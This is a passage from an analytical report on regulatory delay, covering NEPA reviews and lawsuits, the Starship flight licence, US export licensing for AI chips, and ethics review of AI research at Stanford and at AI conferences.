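The lawsuit rate is higher still for big construction projects. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson, in a 2023 study of 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018, found that 28% faced lawsuits before construction. Of those lawsuits, 89% included a NEPA claim. Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. The one-in-450 rate is therefore a fair description of federal decisions in general, but not of the projects that politicians complain about.

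A NEPA lawsuit lasts a median of 23 months, according to Ruple and Race. If 28% of large projects face one, and every lawsuit delays its project from start to finish, litigation adds about 6.4 months to the average large project. This estimate is probably too high, because a developer can often build during a lawsuit unless a judge forbids it. But lenders may refuse to finance a power plant whose permit a court could cancel. The average also doesn't help a developer who has to plan for a possible two-year delay.

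The threat of lawsuits can lengthen reviews even when nobody sues. Fleischman and colleagues cite a 2011 survey of Forest Service team leaders, who said they chose between an assessment and an EIS based mainly on the risk of controversy and litigation rather than the project's likely effects. Other research they cite found that planners made projects less ambitious and did more detailed analysis to prevent lawsuits. Counts of court cases do not capture these effects.

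Critics add that a light review doesn't protect a project from a lawsuit. In Greenwire's *Study counters claim that NEPA hobbles projects* (2020), Bill Imbergamo of the Federal Forest Resource Coalition, a timber group, described a Forest Service project that went through an expedited process and then lost years to a legal challenge. Susan Jane Brown of the Western Environmental Law Center replied that the real causes of delay were staffing, training and declining budgets. Both could be right, since Brown was describing delays before a decision and Imbergamo delays after it.

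### Are shorter reviews sued more often?

Opponents of deadlines argue that a rushed EIS will have gaps, and that the lawsuit over those gaps will take more time than the agency saved. Ruple and Race tested this by comparing the median time to complete an EIS with a litigation ratio for eight agencies or groups of agencies. The ratio is an agency's share of EIS lawsuits divided by its share of EISs, so an agency with a ratio of 1 is sued in proportion to the number of EISs it produces.

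| Agency | Median years to decision | Litigation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Department of Energy | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Forest Service | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Department of Defense, without the Army Corps | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 6.9 | 0.3 |

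The two slowest agencies have the fewest lawsuits relative to their output, which fits the theory. But the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and most of it comes from the highway agency. On the medians in the table, the correlation between review time and lawsuits is about −0.45 with that agency and −0.09 without it.

The agencies also do very different things. The Forest Service has to balance logging against wildlife on land that many groups care about, and it would probably face lawsuits however long its reviews took. A fair test would compare quick and slow statements of the same kind within one agency.

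Ruple and Race warn that litigation delays could more than cancel the time saved by a faster review. Suppose a reform shortens the EIS by 12 months and a lawsuit delays the project by 23 months. The reform would have to raise the chance of a lawsuit by more than 52 percentage points for the project to lose time on average. Nothing in the eight-agency table suggests an effect that large. The warning makes more sense for a reform that saves only a month or two, where a rise of five to nine points would cancel the savings.

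### Deadlines and page limits since 2023

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023 set legal deadlines of two years for an EIS and one year for an assessment, and it allows extensions where necessary. It also limited the main text of an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and an assessment to 75.

The early figures show little effect from the deadlines. Agencies finished 41% of the impact statements published in 2024 within two years, the same share as in 2022, before the law existed. Most of the 2024 statements began before the deadlines, so the unchanged share isn't evidence that the deadlines failed.

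In June 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) sent Congress a list of missed deadlines for 153 assessments and two impact statements. The low number of impact statements means almost nothing because the count ended on 3 June 2025, exactly two years after the law took effect, when even a statement begun on the law's first day was only just falling due.

Agencies reported the count of assessments voluntarily, and more than half were from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Forest Service reported 22. In the older records, its median assessment took more than a year, and it started 153 of them in 2018. If it had started as many in the law's first year and worked at the same speed, more than 75 of them would have run late, compared with the 22 it reported. The agency may have become faster, started fewer assessments, granted itself extensions or left some out. The list doesn't show which.

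Page limits have had a clearer result. Zapatka and Landau found that the median energy EIS fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law, not counting appendices, while assessments stayed about the same length. Still, 35% of the later statements exceeded even the 300-page limit, and nobody has shown that the shorter statements took less time. An agency that wants to protect itself in court can also move material to the appendices, which the law doesn't limit.

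A less publicised option is for an agency to write one programmatic EIS for a whole region or technology, then a shorter, "tiered" review for each project. In Zapatka and Landau's data, a tiered EIS took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for a standard one, and the programmatic EIS took 914. Since each tiered EIS saves 494 days, this approach would reduce total review time once two projects had used it. The first developer could still wait longer than with a standard EIS. The samples are small, so these figures are only a rough guide.

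### Changes since 2025

The government has changed review policy so much since then that researchers will struggle to separate the effects. *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026), a website that tracks environmental impact statements, lists eight policy changes between July 2020 and September 2025. In April 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had governed NEPA reviews for over four decades. In July 2025 Congress let applicants pay 125% of the cost of a review in exchange for a limit of one year for an impact statement or 180 days for an environmental assessment. Comparing applicants who paid with those who didn't would be misleading, since those most willing to pay are likely to be the ones whose projects are otherwise ready.

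In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. The federal rail regulator had written an EIS of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court rejected it because it did not adequately cover the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The justices reversed without dissent. The Court held that judges must defer substantially to agencies on how much detail an EIS needs, and that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects.

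If agencies write long statements mainly because they fear judges, the Supreme Court's May 2025 ruling should make statements shorter and reduce the number of lawsuits that succeed. Court figures for 2025 show no drop in rulings or rise in government wins. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 appeals court decisions on NEPA that year, above the average of 23 a year since 2006. Agencies won 71% of them outright, compared with 19 of 26 (73%) in 2024. But some of the 2025 decisions came before the Supreme Court's, and because appeals take years, nearly all of them concerned reviews written under the old standard. The number of new lawsuits, or the length of statements begun after May 2025, would be a better early sign.

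In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for finishing environmental assessments of certain energy and mining projects in about 14 days and environmental impact statements in about 28. The old regulations gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft impact statement, so a 28-day review has to shorten or drop that comment period.

One of the first projects was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, which the department approved in May 2025 after an 11-day assessment. The owner, Anfield Energy, did not break ground until November. It also plans to process the ore at a mill that has been idle since the early 1980s and needs its own approvals. Cutting the federal review from a year to 11 days would therefore have brought forward the first saleable uranium by much less than a year. Measuring the difference properly would require dates of first production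 for the emergency projects and for similar mines that went through the ordinary process.

The law President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, with its 150-day limit on filing lawsuits, is too new to have produced results. It may be easier to evaluate than the earlier changes because it mostly affects what happens after the review ends.

### The fifth Starship flight

SpaceX's fifth test of Starship, its largest rocket, is unusually useful for measuring delay because both the company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, published dates. The FAA's licence for the fourth flight, in June 2024, allowed repeat flights as long as the rocket and the flight plan stayed the same.

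SpaceX changed the plan because it wanted the first stage, the booster, to fly back to the launch site in Texas, where two mechanical arms on the tower would catch it. The returning booster would cause a sonic boom near the coast. The ring that separates the two stages would also fall in a different part of the Gulf of Mexico.

In a post on 10 September 2024, SpaceX said that its Starship rocket had been ready since the first week of August. It said the FAA had moved the expected licence date from mid-September to late November, and it blamed the delay of more than two months on "superfluous environmental analysis". The FAA replied that SpaceX had chosen to change the flight, and had sent new information in mid-August showing that the environmental effects would cover a larger area than before.

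The FAA issued the licence on 12 October, and Starship flew the next day. The tower caught the booster at the first attempt.

The delay is different for each starting point:

| Counted from | Delay to the licence |
|---|---|
| Early August, when SpaceX said the rocket was ready | About 66 days |
| Mid-August, when the FAA said it received the new information | About 58 days |
| Mid-September, the earlier licence date | About 27 days |

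In a public post, SpaceX predicted a delay of more than two months from mid-September, but the actual delay was about four weeks. The post is therefore poor evidence of how long the delay lasted, since its forecast was wrong by at least six weeks. SpaceX wasn't necessarily exaggerating, because it was repeating the FAA's own estimate, and its public complaint may have helped shorten the delay.

The review covered safety as well as the environment. The FAA had to judge the danger to people and property from a booster returning to land, and also consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about the sonic boom and the National Marine Fisheries Service about the ring. For the environmental part, it re-evaluated a 2022 assessment to decide whether the changes required a fuller study, and did not write a new EIS. SpaceX complained that the consultations could last 60 days and that a new question could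 restart the 60 days. Because the safety and environmental work overlapped, removing only the environmental part would have saved less than the full wait, and possibly very little.

This is still one of the clearest cases of review holding up a technology project. SpaceX had built the rocket and employed the launch crew, but couldn't take the obvious next step without the licence. If its August date is right, the review as a whole delayed the flight by up to ten weeks. SpaceX might have shortened the delay by sending the details of the sonic boom and the ring earlier, if its engineers had settled the plan in time.

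It is harder to say how much the wait slowed Starship's development. The FAA approved the sixth flight under the same licence, and SpaceX launched it on 19 November, 37 days after the fifth, compared with 129 days between the fourth and fifth. SpaceX kept building rockets during the wait, so it could make up part of the lost time, but not the ten weeks its engineers spent without catch data that might have changed the design of later boosters.

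### Data centres

Most American data centres are built on private land with private money, so NEPA usually doesn't apply unless the developer needs federal land, a federal grant or loan, or a federal permit, such as one to fill a wetland. Solar power is similar. Zapatka and Landau cite an estimate that about 95% of installed solar capacity is on private land.

The government has nonetheless treated NEPA as an obstacle to AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to find exclusions that would cover large data centres, and to presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. Congress had already exempted certain semiconductor projects through the Building Chips in America Act, signed in October 2024, if they started before the end of that year and federal grants covered less than 10% of their cost. The Department of Energy has also offered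 land at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for data centres and power plants. NEPA would normally apply there, so these sites will be the best place to see whether faster federal review gets a data centre built sooner.

Elsewhere, developers more often wait for electricity. A large data centre may need as much power as a city, and in the busiest markets a new grid connection can take years. As with the wind farm in the earlier example, a permit adds no delay if it is obtained during a longer wait for the grid. NEPA can still delay a project indirectly, because the power line or gas pipeline that serves the site may need its own federal review. A record of data centre permits alone would not include that delay.

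Local opposition is the other common obstacle. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, estimated that opponents had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The total is a weak measure of delay because it counts the full value of every affected project, whether it lost a month or was never built. Some of the blocked projects will also have moved to another county. These disputes mostly concern zoning, noise, water and electricity bills, which local councils and state regulators decide, so a faster NEPA review wouldn't settle them.

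A developer in a hurry may also start before the permit arrives. xAI began running gas turbines at its first data centre in Memphis in 2024 because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. The county issued an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025, after residents and environmental groups had objected for months. The permit took a long time but delayed the computers very little, because the company didn't wait for it. People living nearby breathed the exhaust in the meantime.

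## How long export licences take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that it took an average of 62 days to process each export licence application in 2025. In a survey of US technology companies a few months later, more than half reported average waits of more than 180 days. Most of the gap arises because the two figures cover different applications. Some of the longest waits also had little to do with review, because applications sat at BIS while its leaders decided on a policy.

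### The 90-day clock

The limit of 90 calendar days is the total of eight shorter limits, which BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* sets out:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application, then decides it or sends it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The other agencies, usually Defense, Energy and State, recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
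| If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| An agency that objects may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| An agency that objects may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary, decides | 11 | 85 |
| An agency that still objects may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

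An application can take the full 90 days only if the agencies keep disagreeing until the dispute reaches the President. If no agency objects, the steps add up to 39 days, plus the time BIS needs to issue the licence. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases that year, and 45 went on to the advisory committee. BIS processed 37,943 applications that year, so about 98% never reached the first stage of a dispute.

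BIS's 62-day average is well below the 90-day benchmark, as it has told Congress, but 39 days is a fairer standard for a routine application. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to speed up licensing, points out that in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress said BIS should generally decide within 30 days.

The clock can stop while BIS waits for the applicant's answers or during checks on the foreign buyer. It can also stop while the applicant negotiates changes after BIS has warned that it intends to refuse, or while the government asks another government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. The 30 days' notice to Congress required for some sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria doesn't count either. The exceptions don't include holds ordered by BIS's leaders while they reconsider policy, so the clock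 should keep running during those holds.

If another agency gives no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection, but an application stays open when BIS itself misses the 90-day limit.

### The official record

| Period | Applications processed | Mean days |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) | 37,943 | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | Not given | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 |

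The two later averages come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which reports processing times by calendar year despite its title. The switch from fiscal to calendar years leaves the last three months of 2023 out of both series. It can't explain the size of the increase, from 38 days to 60, because the average would be similar over any twelve months if waits had stayed the same.

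The official average time to get an export licence rose by 22 days in 2024, before the complaints began, and by only two more in 2025, when exporters say licensing broke down. Either the exporters are exaggerating or the official average misses much of what happened in 2025.

The 62-day average probably misses many applications, because it doesn't include cases that are still open. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from 2026, cites two people familiar with the data who said that BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024. Another person, who knew the bureau's operations, said that applications fell by 15%. If both figures are right, and BIS roughly kept up with applications in 2024, it decided about 40,700 cases that year. In 2025 it would have received about 34,600 and decided 30,500, leaving about 4,000 more open cases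 at the end of the year than at the start.

The person who defended the bureau blamed the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. About 4,000 applications would arrive in 43 days, which roughly matches the backlog. But the shutdown could account for all of them only if licensing stopped completely and staff made up none of the lost work by December, whereas BIS says the shutdown slowed reviews. The backlog also began earlier. Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report from 1 August, described thousands of stalled applications two months before the shutdown. One US official called it the longest backlog in more than three decades.

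The official figure could miss a large part of the delay because it leaves out open cases, but this probably doesn't account for all of what exporters report. If the 4,000 extra cases all took 300 days, the mean for applications submitted in 2025 would be about 90 days, which is 50% above the official figure but half the 180 days exporters report.

### What exporters report

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters between January and March 2026. The resulting paper, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, is based on 31 usable responses, mostly from large semiconductor companies. Of those who gave an average review time, 56% put it above 180 days, including 33% who put it at 300 days or more, and 22% said it was within the legal limit. These percentages fit 27 answers, which would mean 15, 9 and 6 companies. About two-thirds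 of respondents said review times had increased significantly over the past year.

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran its own survey in July 2026 and also got 31 responses. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reported that 66% of companies had been waiting at least three months for licences and 31% had been waiting one to two years. Fifty-six per cent said comparable licences took one to three months before the present administration.

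The two surveys don't necessarily confirm each other, because both reached technology companies through business associations and some companies may have answered both.

Licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to figures the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, collected from its members. That is 14 days longer than the official 2025 average of 62 days, which is a better comparison than the 38 days of fiscal 2023 that Bloomberg used when it said the wait had roughly doubled. A person familiar with the bureau replied that chips need a licence for an allied country only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the 76-day average covers unusually sensitive sales, which would be expected to take somewhat longer.

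### Why the figures disagree

Much of the difference comes from what the applications are for. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed about 12,300 applications for military items, such as aircraft parts, and 6,100 for firearms and related goods. These made up nearly half of all applications, and BIS denied very few of them. A chip company files few applications of either kind, so its experience can be much worse than the average even if both are reported accurately.

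China probably accounts for much of the rest. In the CSIS survey, 77% of respondents named it as a primary market. The median review time was 210 days for the 20 companies that did so and 135 days for the 7 that did not. Several companies said BIS seemed to hold applications for China at the last stage until the agency's leaders gave guidance. CSIS notes that such applications may raise harder security questions, and that it did not ask companies to compare waits for different destinations.

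BIS also averages over applications, whereas CSIS counted companies. If one company files 90 applications that take 40 days each and another files 10 that take 300 days each, the average application takes 66 days, but the average of the two companies' averages is 170 days.

The council's question about pending licences raises the figures further. The 31% includes companies with only one application in 100 stuck for a year, as well as companies whose applications are all stuck. Slow cases are also overrepresented, because they are more likely to be open when a survey arrives.

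Companies with bad experiences were also more likely to answer, as CSIS acknowledges. Three trade associations, including the chipmakers' group, distributed the questionnaire, and their members would gain from faster licensing. The associations did not fund the study, write the questions or review the results, so they probably influenced only who received the survey and who chose to answer it.

Each figure is still useful for a particular question:

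| Question | Best available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the applications decided in 2025 take on average? | 62 days (BIS) | No median, and no open cases |
| How long do chip exports to allies take? | 76 days (industry data, in TTNews) | Members' own figures for six months |
| How long might a large chip company that sells to China wait? | About 210 days (CSIS) | 20 companies, which chose to answer |
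| Do some applications stay open for more than a year? | Yes, at 31% of companies (Zheng) | Doesn't show how many applications |
| How long will an application submitted today take? | None | Nobody has published results for all the applications submitted in one period |

The 62-day figure is the better starting point for an argument about export licensing as a whole, with the caveat that it is probably too low. The survey figures are better for an argument about advanced chips and China, which most of the AI debate is about.

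### Review and policy holds

An export may have to wait for a review, in which officials examine the buyer and the goods, or for a policy decision on whether the government will allow such exports, known as a policy hold. The applicant can't ship in either case, but hiring more reviewers helps only with reviews.

In February 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association said that the acting head of BIS, James Rockas, wanted to check licensing against the new administration's policy, and that officers had put some applications in "hold" status, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). BIS staff told companies they didn't know when the hold would end. Bloomberg later reported that officers had instructions to suspend all processing, and that the pause was still in effect in March.

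The best-known case is Nvidia's H20, a chip the company designed to stay within US limits on sales to China. Nvidia could ship it without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the government told the company it needed one. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the reversal about three months later. On 14 July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would get licences. By 1 August the Commerce Department had still issued none, according to Reuters' sources, and it issued the first about a week later.

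Sales therefore stopped for about 121 days. The government opposed them for the first 96 and took the other 25 to issue licences after changing its mind. If Nvidia applied around 14 July, BIS's records would show a 25-day case, which is faster than average. Processing times alone would not reveal the longer stoppage, but blaming licence review for all four months would overstate its effect nearly fivefold.

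The same sequence followed for a more powerful chip, the H200, except that China's government also had to agree. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) followed 36 days later, on 13 January, and provided for case-by-case review if the exporter met certain security conditions. The rule, in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed.

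On 24 February a Commerce official told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but no chips had arrived and Nvidia was waiting for Beijing, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

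In August, China allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, added that each company must keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside mainland China. Chinese chipmakers had already taken much of the market. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported this autumn that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, which suggests that BIS can move quickly when its leaders want a sale to go ahead. Even so, the next-quarter forecast Nvidia published with its results on 17 November 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

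From about May, a faster US review would have sped up few H200 sales, because the buyers still needed permission from their own government.

### Staff, leaders and rules

BIS was short of licensing staff before 2025. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that Export Administration, the part of the bureau that handles licences, had 217 funded posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. The number of applications processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, which raised the number per post from about 114 to about 174. The bureau's total funding roughly doubled over this period, but most of the new posts went to enforcement and to a new office that examines foreign technology in US communications networks. BIS had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016.

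GAO also found procedural delays. Officials at other agencies sometimes recommended refusing an application just to trigger the dispute process, because that was the surest way to see all the information BIS held. Disputes over licence conditions sent more cases to the same process. Giving other agencies better access to BIS's files would cut some of this time without relaxing any controls.

Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the licensing unit's 218 employees had left by the spring of 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers, and that the whole bureau had shrunk by 19% since 2024. Congress raised the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23%, though mostly for enforcement. Applications fell by 15% but staff fell by nearly a fifth, so by the queue formula an office already close to capacity would fall further behind.

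Staff losses can't explain the increase to 60 days in 2024, because most of the departures came later. A growing caseload or harder cases are more likely causes, but BIS hasn't published the data needed to tell.

Kessler's own review of licences may be another bottleneck. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, although his predecessors rarely looked at individual ones. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, so spending five minutes on each would take over eight hours. He reportedly has software to speed this up, and the person who defended the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog. If the reports are right, hiring more officers would mainly increase the number of applications waiting for his review.

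BIS has also deliberately become stricter. It says the previous administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers, and that it granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. Some exporters waiting on such sales would have been refused anyway, but a prompt refusal would have let them stop holding stock for a customer they could never supply.

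On 15 April 2026, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced a House bill to speed up licensing. It says that the Secretary of Commerce "should" decide on an application within 90 days of submission. If no decision comes within 120 days, BIS must tell the applicant why. The bill neither approves late applications automatically nor provides money for staff, so it would do little to enforce the deadline.

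Its reporting rules would be more useful. Every quarter, BIS would have to give Congress the mean and median times from submission to decision, broken down by country and product type. It would also have to report the number of applications on hold and the reasons any had been open for 90 days or more. These figures would settle much of the argument between BIS and the exporters. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS for an important missing figure, the total number of applications received, to compare with the total processed.

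### Britain's record and licence exemptions

Britain publishes much better data. Its Export Control Joint Unit aims to finish 70% of applications for a standard licence, which covers specified goods for a specified recipient, within 20 working days and 99% within 60. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025), the unit finished 60% of 15,464 applications within 20 working days in 2024, up from 52% in 2023.

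The 60% figure looks too high. For 2024, the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives separate figures for an old computer system, where 60% of applications were finished within 20 working days, and its replacement, where 47% were. Together, that is 8,666 applications, or 56% of the total.

In 2025 the combined share fell to about 53%, and about 88% of applications took no more than 60 working days. The unit has met its 99% target only twice since 2013. It blames more complicated cases, sanctions on Russia and the move to the new system, and says the number of applications stayed fairly steady. The figures improved in the first quarter of 2026, when the new system, which now handles most applications, finished 66% of its cases within 20 working days, with a median of 16, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls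 commentary* (2026).

British and American licensing times are not directly comparable. Britain's 2025 median of 19 working days, or about 27 calendar days, is less than half the American figure, but the American figure is a mean. Britain also excludes days when the exporter is answering questions, and its new system restarts the clock whenever the exporter amends the application. The mix of goods differs as well.

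In the CSIS survey, respondents who knew about other countries' systems said that most US allies finish reviews within 60 days. Britain's published figures are roughly consistent with that.

Governments can also remove the wait by exempting trade with trusted countries. In April 2024 BIS dropped the licence requirement for many exports to Australia and the United Kingdom, the two US partners in the AUKUS security pact. From September 2024 the State Department, which licenses weapons, exempted many defence exports to approved users in both countries, and Britain issued a matching general licence. These exemptions cover only part of the trade, and the United States was still the most common destination for British standard licences in 2025, with 637.

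Exemptions can raise an office's average processing time, because the applications they remove are mostly quick ones. But the effect is too small to explain the rise in the US average. If BIS had lost 2,000 applications that took 20 days each from its 2023 caseload, the mean would have risen from 38 days to 39. The processing data would not show the benefit to exempted exporters, because they no longer need to apply for a licence.

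### Lost sales

In the CSIS survey, 54% of companies said they had lost business because of licensing delays. Of those that gave a figure, 76% reported more than $10 million in delayed exports, and one reported $6.5 billion. CSIS treats the $6.5 billion figure as an outlier. It would equal about three-quarters of the $8.5 billion that US companies exported under BIS licences in fiscal 2023.

A licence that arrives in month eight may still lead to a sale, so a delayed export is not necessarily a lost one. The council's survey asked about losses directly, and 73% of companies reported losing sales to Chinese competitors. But the percentages in that part of the survey are all multiples of one-eleventh, so the 73% probably means 8 companies out of 11. This is good evidence that some companies have lost sales, but 11 companies are far too few to estimate a national total.

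Several other things make lost sales hard to measure:

- BIS might have refused the licence, in which case the control cost the sale and the delay didn't.
- The customer may have wanted a local supplier anyway. China's government has encouraged its companies to buy Chinese chips.
- The exporter may have sold the goods to somebody else. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, so lost Chinese orders don't appear to have left it short of customers.
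- Some companies stop bidding for contracts that would need a licence, and those sales leave no record at BIS.

Foreign competition strengthens the exporters' case. In the council's survey, 82% of responding companies said that comparable products were available from non-US suppliers for most of their pending licences. A Chinese customer who can buy an equivalent machine from a Japanese company has no reason to wait eight months, and in that case the delay probably does little for US security.

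Researchers could use the AUKUS exemptions to measure the sales lost to licensing. They could compare exports of newly exempt goods to Australia and Britain, before and after April 2024, with exports of the same goods to Japan, which didn't get the exemption. Faster growth in the exempt trade would suggest that licensing had been holding sales back. The comparison would be less reliable for defence goods, because the pact itself was meant to increase that trade.

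For most products, a slow export licence delays the sale but not development, because the company has already designed the product. The main exception is the deemed export licence, which an employer needs before it can share controlled technology with some foreign nationals working in the United States. In the council's survey, 35% of companies complained of delays to these licences, and some said they had trouble staffing research projects as a result. These delays can slow development itself, since an engineer can't work on a new chip without access to the design files.

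## Ethics boards and ethics review for AI research and products

No company appears to publish how long its AI ethics reviews take, whereas export licensing has an official average. Neither the people who say that ethics boards slow AI companies down nor those who deny it have dated cases to cite. Records are better outside companies. Stanford University gives a rough time for its review of AI research grants, and AI conferences count the papers they flag. These reviews seem to delay researchers by days or weeks at most, partly because most of them happen when there is little left to delay.

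### Stanford's review of AI grants

Researchers who win a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) can't receive the money until they complete an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) write in *ESR* that they attached the review to funding because most AI research at the university never goes to an IRB, but researchers often seek funding.

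Applicants add a statement of about a page to their proposal, naming the risks to society and the design choices that will reduce them. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two faculty members read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the projects with the highest scores. The panel then clears each project or asks the researchers to respond. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's leadership decides, according to Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants.

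In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from ten of the 35 seeking small "seed" grants, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. One team was building AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged. The panel pointed out that such a system might concentrate on the students who were least likely to drop out. The team promised to work with experts in educational equity and to test the system on diverse groups. Keeping such promises can add later work that isn't counted in the length of the review.

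The panel gives its feedback over one to two weeks, according to Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review*. This is the organisers' description, not an average of dated cases, and it includes no figure for the slowest reviews. The review starts only after HAI has judged the proposals on merit, so it probably delays funding by most of the time it takes.

Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) listed a deadline of 15 September, with results due by late November. HAI sent notifications on 10 December, 86 days after the deadline, so a two-week ethics review would account for about 16% of that wait. But HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports that the winners learned of their grants in April 2026, more than six months after the deadline. The December notices may have gone only to finalists. Without dates for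 the ethics review, outsiders cannot tell whether it caused any of the extra wait.

A delayed grant doesn't always delay the research. A team that needs the grant to hire a student has to wait for it, but one researcher told Bernstein and colleagues that the panel had commented on data the team had already collected. That team had evidently started without the grant.

HAI could remove most of the delay by running the ethics review alongside the merit review, but the ethics panel would then have to read every proposal. In the 2025 round, 272 teams applied and 29 won, so the panel would have had about nine times as much to read. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff could sort the proposals first and halve the number that faculty read. Stanford HAI (2024) suggested that the National Science Foundation add one or two ethics reviewers to existing merit panels, which might take less time than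 a separate process.

### What the researchers thought

Everyone who answered a survey about Stanford's ethics and society review was willing to go through it again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Among those the panel had not asked to respond, 37% would do it again only if required. Bernstein had expected researchers to complain about red tape, he said in Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

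The survey went to the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and people from 23 projects replied. The panel had supported all 35 projects, so the survey left out anyone who had lost a grant or decided not to apply. Some of the researchers had applied because of the ethics review. None of the prepared interview questions was about delay, although people could raise it when asked what had been least helpful.

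In interviews, four researchers named concrete changes they had made, and one said the team might rebuild its whole project around privacy. Another, after several rounds with the panel, said the last round felt "a little bit like busy work" because the questions weren't going to change the design. An engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking up bad uses for their technology. Nearly all the interviewees said they would not have had time for a more burdensome process.

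By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. One team, which wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, realised while writing its statement that the tool could help someone design poisons. After consulting officials and industry, the researchers asked the panel for more guidance than the rules required, and the panel began work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* kept the ethics review, with proposals due on 18 August and results in November.

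### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems, and specialists may then examine it.

| Conference | Papers flagged or referred | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 | 0.14% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 | 4.37% |
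| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 | 3.77% |
| ICLR 2022 | 107 | Not given |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 | Not given |

The NeurIPS figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS. For 2020, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. The 2020 share is based on the total of 9,467 submissions given in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The number of papers flagged has risen steeply, but it doesn't measure delay.

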